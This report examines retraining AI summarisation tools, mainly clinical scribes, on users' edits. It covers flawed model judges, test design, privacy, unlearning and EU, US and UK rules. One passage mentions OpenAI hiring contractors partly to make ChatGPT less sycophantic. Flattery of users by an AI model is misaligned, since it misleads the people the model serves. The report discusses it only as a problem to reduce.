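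Researchers began with errors they had planted. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command that deleted inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the planted errors when it saw a simulated user's correction and 86.3% when it didn't. The researchers then used 1,000 real complaints, and counted a case as decisive if only the answer revised with feedback fixed the problem.

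| Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer in decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore preferred the unfixed answer in most of the large model's decisive cases. This seems to be partly because models changed tone and formatting more when they had no feedback, and the judge appeared to reward those changes. The judging model's own ability also matters. On planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash recognised the smaller model's fix 87.7% of the time when it could also have fixed the error alone, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the user's help.

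Yet when the planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the one without it at least 96.6% of the time. It can evidently detect such errors, but probably misses them when the answers also differ in length, order and polish, as summaries from two models usually do.

The figures for real complaints are much less reliable than those for planted errors because people agreed only weakly with the model that judged whether revisions had fixed the problem. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for the 63 real complaints that people could assess. If people and the model had each judged 70% of revisions successful, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on about 68% of revisions, compared with 58% by chance.

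The judge's choices are another reason for doubt. Across all the real complaints, it preferred the large model's feedback-based revision 32.5% of the time. It did so about as often (34.0%) in the decisive cases, where that revision had supposedly fixed something the other had missed. Either the judge can't detect these fixes, or many of the "decisive" cases weren't decisive. For the small model, the figure rose from 35.0% to 54.0%, so there the label evidently captured a real difference.

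The two evaluations also measured different things, because the model that decided whether a problem was fixed had seen the complaint and the judge had not. A revision written in response to a complaint is more likely to pass a check against that complaint. In Liu and colleagues' results on LMSYS, the scoring model preferred the answer that used the complaint in 48% of comparisons when it could read the complaint, but in only 19% when it couldn't. Even when it could read the complaint, the results showed no advantage in using the feedback.

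The papers may conflict less than they seem to. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors revised answers but did not train a model. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but that is untested. They also removed complaints that would not help other users, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe, and kept only 47.9% of complaints. Liu and colleagues trained on negative feedback without that filter. Like a personal edit, a complaint can improve the answer for the person who made it but be poor training data for a model that serves everyone.

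The evidence from planted errors gives developers good reason to distrust a model judge that simply picks the better of two texts. An edited summary leaves less doubt about what the user wanted, because the user has written it out. But when a judge compares drafts from the old and retrained models, it may still favour smoother prose and miss the restored dose. Airbnb's small gain from training on agents' edits was measured using GPT-4o's scores, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

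### What a sound test would measure

The live trial described earlier, in which some users get the retrained model and others the old one, should assign users or visits to the models at random and run both models in the same weeks on the same mix of work. Otherwise, a change in the users could be mistaken for a change in the model. Edit counts are worth keeping as a description of what users did, but they shouldn't decide which model writes better summaries.

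Reviewers should check the drafts against the source to see whether the model improved, and the signed notes to see whether anyone benefited. They should do this without knowing which model wrote the drafts. If the drafts get better but the signed notes don't, users are probably checking the drafts less. Measuring agreement with clinicians' own notes can't replace this review, because Jeong and colleagues found that agreement rose even as the models' summaries contained more invented information.

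The study of hospital summaries that used percentage edited as its main outcome also included a comparison of this kind. Eight hospital doctors with no previous connection to the study each spent ten minutes reading a patient's record before comparing two edited summaries. Two doctors assessed each pair, without knowing whether a physician or a model had written the originals.

Reviewers should count omissions separately. A reviewer who starts with the summary can miss a gap for the same reason the user did, so it would be safer to list the important facts in the source first and then look for them in the summary. The list should include drugs the doctor decided to stop and symptoms the patient denied. Reviewers should also record how serious each omission is, because a trial that adds up errors without weighing them would have the same main fault as edit distance.

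Developers also have to use the same definition of an error for both models. In *One note in three*, the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard applied. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in that audit, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. A developer who used different checklists for the old and new models could find almost any result.

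The test should measure the time users spend reading and typing, because most people use these tools to save time. O'Kane and colleagues note that studies seldom measure the burden of editing. Average time savings can also hide large differences between users. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that clinicians who used a scribe for more than half their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% of users did so. People who find a tool helpful probably use it more, which is another reason to assign models at random. A fall in review time is an improvement only if the signed notes are at least as accurate as before.

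Note length needs monitoring for the same reason. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* treats a change in length as a warning about usability and quality, not as proof that a note is better. Longer notes may contain more detail, but they take longer to review and can make important information harder to find.

Checking thousands of summaries by hand is expensive, so most developers will want a model judge to help. They can test the judge first by planting errors in accurate summaries, such as a missing allergy, a reversed decision about a drug or a dose with an extra zero, and then rewriting the summaries in different styles. They should give the judge the source and ask it specific questions about it, rather than ask it to choose between summaries. If the judge misses the planted errors when the style varies, developers have little reason to trust its assessment of the retrained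 model.

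## Checks and legal duties before a retrained model is released

No maker of a summarisation tool appears to have published its full procedure for releasing a model retrained on users' edits. This section draws on Cursor's account of how it updates its coding model, US guidance for makers of medical devices, and guidance for English clinics and hospitals that use AI scribes.

The US guidance is the most detailed. Makers of medical devices normally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell a significantly changed version. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how they can get planned changes to an AI model authorised in advance. Most summarisation tools are not medical devices, but the checks in this guidance would suit them too.

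### Preparing the edits

For each edit, a developer should first record the user's name (or a code that stands for it), their specialty, the date, and which version of the model wrote the draft. If an account turns out to have made false edits, the developer can then find and remove them all. The developer can also use the record to limit or weight each user's contribution. The record won't reveal honest mistakes, such as a careful consultant mistyping a dose.

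Edits have to be checked against their source early, because the source may be deleted. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows clinics to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them for longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A developer could sort the edits before the deletion and keep only the result, such as a tag showing that the recording never mentioned a drug the user added.

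The next step is to remove private data. Software can find most names, phone numbers and record numbers, but it can miss details that identify someone only when combined, such as a rare disease, a job and a village. It can also remove too much, for example by deleting a diagnosis of Parkinson's because it mistakes "Parkinson's" for a surname.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Summaries from ChatGPT's memory can also give reviewers context about a user (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats*, 2026). Anthropic told Cox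 that it uses human review too.

Developers of summarisation tools face the same conflict. Expert review is one of the best ways to find bad edits, but it means more people read what patients told their doctors. Having a hospital's own staff review its edits would reduce this exposure, though those reviewers may share their colleagues' habits.

### Testing the new model against the old

Before training, the developer should set aside a test set of sources with summaries that experts have written or checked. The FDA defines test data as data that are never used in training, and recommends that they generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. For a scribe, splitting the notes at random wouldn't be enough, because two notes on the same patient may share a paragraph of medical history, and a model trained on one would have an unfair advantage on the other.

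A test set like this can catch a general fall in accuracy. If it includes older kinds of notes, it can also catch forgetting that replay failed to prevent. Rare errors are harder to detect. If experts find no dangerous error in 300 test summaries, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. For a tool that writes 100,000 notes a week, that would mean 1,000 dangerous ones. The test set also becomes outdated because it can't show how the model handles drugs that came onto the market after the set was compiled. The FDA therefore recommends that makers explain how newer data will supplement or replace the old.

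Frequent releases create another problem. Cursor, which may release Composer several times a day, first runs each new version against a set of tests to look for significant regressions. Suppose a harmful model has a 5% chance of passing such tests by luck. If the developer tests 20 harmful candidates, and luck on one doesn't affect the others, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

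Adding new test cases regularly helps, as does releasing less often.

The developer then runs the old and new models on the same test set. The FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing it with the original catches slow drift, which can be too small to notice from one release to the next. Neither comparison would flag a fault that was there from the start, such as regularly leaving out what a patient's relatives say, unless the developer also sets a minimum standard.

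The developer should set the pass mark before seeing the results. Under the FDA's recommendations, the maker commits in advance to recording any failure and not releasing the failed change. It may rerun the tests only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the planned change. OpenAI was less strict in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. But a fixed pass mark is not enough if the metric is poor, since a developer who measured only edit distance could pass a worse model.

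### Releasing, monitoring and going back

The next step is to give the new model to a few users, which can reveal problems that a test set doesn't contain, such as slow responses or an unusual note template. A small trial is a poor way to find rare faults. If 1% of a tool's users get the new model and the tool writes 100,000 notes a week, the new model writes about 1,000 of them. A fault that affects one note in 2,000 would have only a 39% chance of appearing in the first week, and someone would still have to notice it. The trial group should also include every specialty, because a model that works well for cardiologists may work badly for paediatricians.

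Monitoring continues after the full release. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises clinics to collect and analyse their own data, independently of the manufacturer. They can use error reports and usage figures, and compare their results with the supplier's. Independence is valuable because a supplier may count a fall in edits as success when the clinic's own audit shows that doctors have stopped checking. Local monitoring can also catch problems that don't show up in an average, such as poor results with a regional accent. However, auditors will miss many omissions if the clinic has deleted the recordings they need.

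The developer should keep the old model ready, along with the prompts and software it ran with, in case the retrained model proves faulty. Restoring the old model stops the faulty one from writing more drafts, but it doesn't correct notes that users have already signed or remove the edits of faulty drafts from the training data. If the developer recorded which version wrote each draft, it can exclude those edits and tell the clinics which notes to check.

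### Why deleting an edit does not remove its effect

Users or patients may later ask a developer to remove an edit. Deleting the stored text keeps it out of future training, but doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. In its simplest form, training changes the weights one small step at a time:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L_i(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $L_i$ is the loss on edit $i$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The gradient $\nabla L_i(w_t)$ gives the direction of the step and depends on the current weights, so each edit influences what the model learns from every later one.

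The developer can't remove an edit's influence just by subtracting the change it made to the model's weights. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each edit moves it halfway towards a target. Edit A has a target of 1, so it moves the weight to 0.5. Edit B has a target of 0.8, so it then moves the weight to 0.65. Subtracting A's step of 0.5 would leave the weight at 0.15, but a model trained only on B would have ended at 0.4.

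Real models have billions of weights, and thousands of training steps may follow a given edit. The surest way to remove the edit's influence is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the edit was used and retrain without it. Researchers are developing faster methods, known as machine unlearning, but a developer who uses one still has to show that it worked.

Even retraining may not remove every effect of a withdrawn edit. Suppose a user wrongly deletes fish oil from a note, and the next model learns to leave supplements out of its drafts. Other users sign those drafts without adding the supplements back, and their edited summaries go into the training data. The first user can withdraw the original edit, but the later summaries still train models to make the same omission. Restoring an old model kept in reserve also brings back the effects of every withdrawn edit it learned from.

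A developer can make withdrawal fairly reliable by starting each round of retraining from the original model and using only edits that users have not withdrawn. Each withdrawal then takes effect at the next release, apart from traces like those in the fish-oil example. If the developer keeps training the latest model instead, a withdrawn edit may affect the tool indefinitely.

### Consent, opt-outs and withdrawn corrections

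An opt-out works best before the company collects the data. IBTimes UK reports that turning off ChatGPT's "Improve" setting keeps new chats out of training but does not apply to earlier ones. A company that offers an AI scribe with a similar setting should tell users this when they first sign in.

Edits in clinical tools usually describe the patient but are made by someone else. A doctor may agree to a supplier's terms without the patient knowing that the edit exists. NHS England suggests that doctors tell patients at the start of an appointment that the scribe will record the conversation and that the clinic will delete the recording once the doctor has checked the notes. The suggested wording leaves a space for other uses but doesn't mention training. Someone who works with the prompts in Project Lily told Cox that ChatGPT users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations,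 and patients may be just as unaware of what happens to edited notes.

The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the duty to inform users falls on the company that collects their data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. For a scribe in England, the clinic is normally the controller, which means it is responsible for deciding how and why to use the data. But NHS England warns that a supplier who makes a significant part of these decisions may become a joint controller and share the legal responsibility. A supplier who chooses to train on edits for its own benefit could well be a joint controller.

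In the June 2026 version of its guidance, NHS England advises that if a patient objects after a clinic has used a scribe with their implied consent, the objection covers only future use. The patient can still object to continued storage of the data. The right to erasure may not apply to data a clinic keeps to provide care, but NHS England recommends judging each request by the reasons for keeping the data. Training a commercial product is a different reason, so a supplier shouldn't assume that the exception covers its training data.

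Corrections that turn out to be wrong need a separate procedure. Suppose a doctor deletes a drug from a summary by mistake, notices a week later and restores it in the patient's record. NHS England's guidance recommends correcting any other records that received the wrong information, but a training set isn't a patient record, and the doctor may not know that the supplier kept the edit. The tool could check for later changes to signed notes and update the stored edits automatically. This would keep the mistake out of the next model's training data, but wouldn't fix a model already trained on it.

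### The EU rule on feedback loops

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has a rule for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must remove the risk that biased outputs feed back into what the system later takes in, or make that risk as small as they can. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

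This describes retraining on edits quite well, since the model's own words become training data when users leave them unchanged. But the paragraph doesn't define "continue to learn", and a developer who retrains a model privately and releases a fixed version every three months might argue that the released system doesn't learn. Other parts of the article apply in either case. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their life, their instructions must state how accurate they are, and developers must, where appropriate, guard against attempts to manipulate the training data. The article also mentions backup plans, which would include keeping an old model ready, as one way to make a system robust.

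The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, so they do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review notes that the listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and that their original date was 2 August 2026.

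Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is debatable whether routine retraining counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a company could release a tool in November 2027 and keep retraining it on users' edits without having to comply.

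Most summarisation tools aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act. A tool that summarises job interviews so that an employer can compare candidates might be, and so might one that summarises asylum interviews for officials in an EU country. But the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, as long as they don't profile people, and makers of summarisation tools are likely to rely on that exemption.

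### Change control plans in the United States

The FDA's plans are optional for device makers and do not require them to retrain in a particular way. A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the maker will manage the data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without another application. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application.

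The plan can cover retraining on new data from the device's intended patients. It must state how often the maker expects to update the model and whether everyone gets the same version. A hospital could have a model adapted to its own patients if the maker explains in advance what would justify the difference. The FDA will also consider models that update automatically, but it warns that these are more complex and suggests limiting how much an update can change the model.

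Open-ended learning from edits fits this system badly, because the FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. "Reduce missed drug doses in cardiology notes" might qualify, but "learn whatever clinicians correct" would be hard to test in advance because nobody knows what clinicians will correct. A developer would probably have to sort the edits first and retrain on one kind at a time.

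The guidance covers only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. US law excludes some administrative and record-keeping software from that definition, so the guidance probably doesn't cover a scribe that only drafts notes. The table shows whether several kinds of tool are likely to be covered, although a product's details and marketing could change the answer.

| Tool | Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act | FDA change control plan |
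|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only drafts notes for review | Probably doesn't apply | Probably not relevant |
| Scribe that also suggests diagnoses | Applies from August 2028 if it is a medical device that needs outside certification | Available if it meets the US definition of a device |
| Job-interview summaries for comparing candidates | May apply from December 2027 | Not relevant |
| Asylum-interview summaries in an EU country | May apply from December 2027 | Not relevant |
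| Ordinary meeting recaps and customer-support notes | Doesn't apply | Not relevant |

Tools in the last row must still comply with data protection law and their customers' contracts, but neither is designed to test whether a new model leaves out more than the old one.

### British guidance on clinical scribes

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, NHS England guidance from April 2025 treated scribes as medical devices if they produced summaries for a medical purpose. But under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026), a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, while one that suggests diagnoses or treatments is.

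A maker's claims can also make a tool a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only writes summaries counts as a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that tools that work in similar ways could face different rules because they are marketed differently. It also argued that a summary which informs a doctor's treatment decision is effectively decision support. The BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that other doctors and patient advocates complained that the ruling leaves clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

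Retraining on edits could move a scribe across this line without anyone intending it. Suppose doctors often add "likely viral, no antibiotics needed" to notes after consultations in which they never said so aloud. A model trained on those edits may start to write the sentence itself, which would mean suggesting a diagnosis and a treatment. In the MHRA's view, unintended outputs don't by themselves give a product a new purpose, but makers should design their products to behave consistently with their stated purpose. It also expects makers to reconsider, every time they change a product, whether the device rules apply. A developer could test how often the new model writes a diagnosis that nobody mentioned in the recording.

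NHS England's guidance doesn't directly address the reuse of edits. Its document on patient information excludes "the development or training of new AI products", and it isn't clear whether that covers retraining an existing scribe. But the document also advises clinics to make sure that suppliers use patient data only for the individual's care. A clinic that follows this advice would normally refuse to let a supplier train a shared model on identifiable notes, unless the two had a separate arrangement with its own legal basis.

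NHS England requires suppliers of all digital products, including scribes that aren't medical devices, to show that they have assessed clinical risks, even for a short pilot. It also asks clinics to review any change in what a product does. A retrained model may look the same as the old one on screen, so clinics would need contracts that require the supplier to announce each new version and share its test results.
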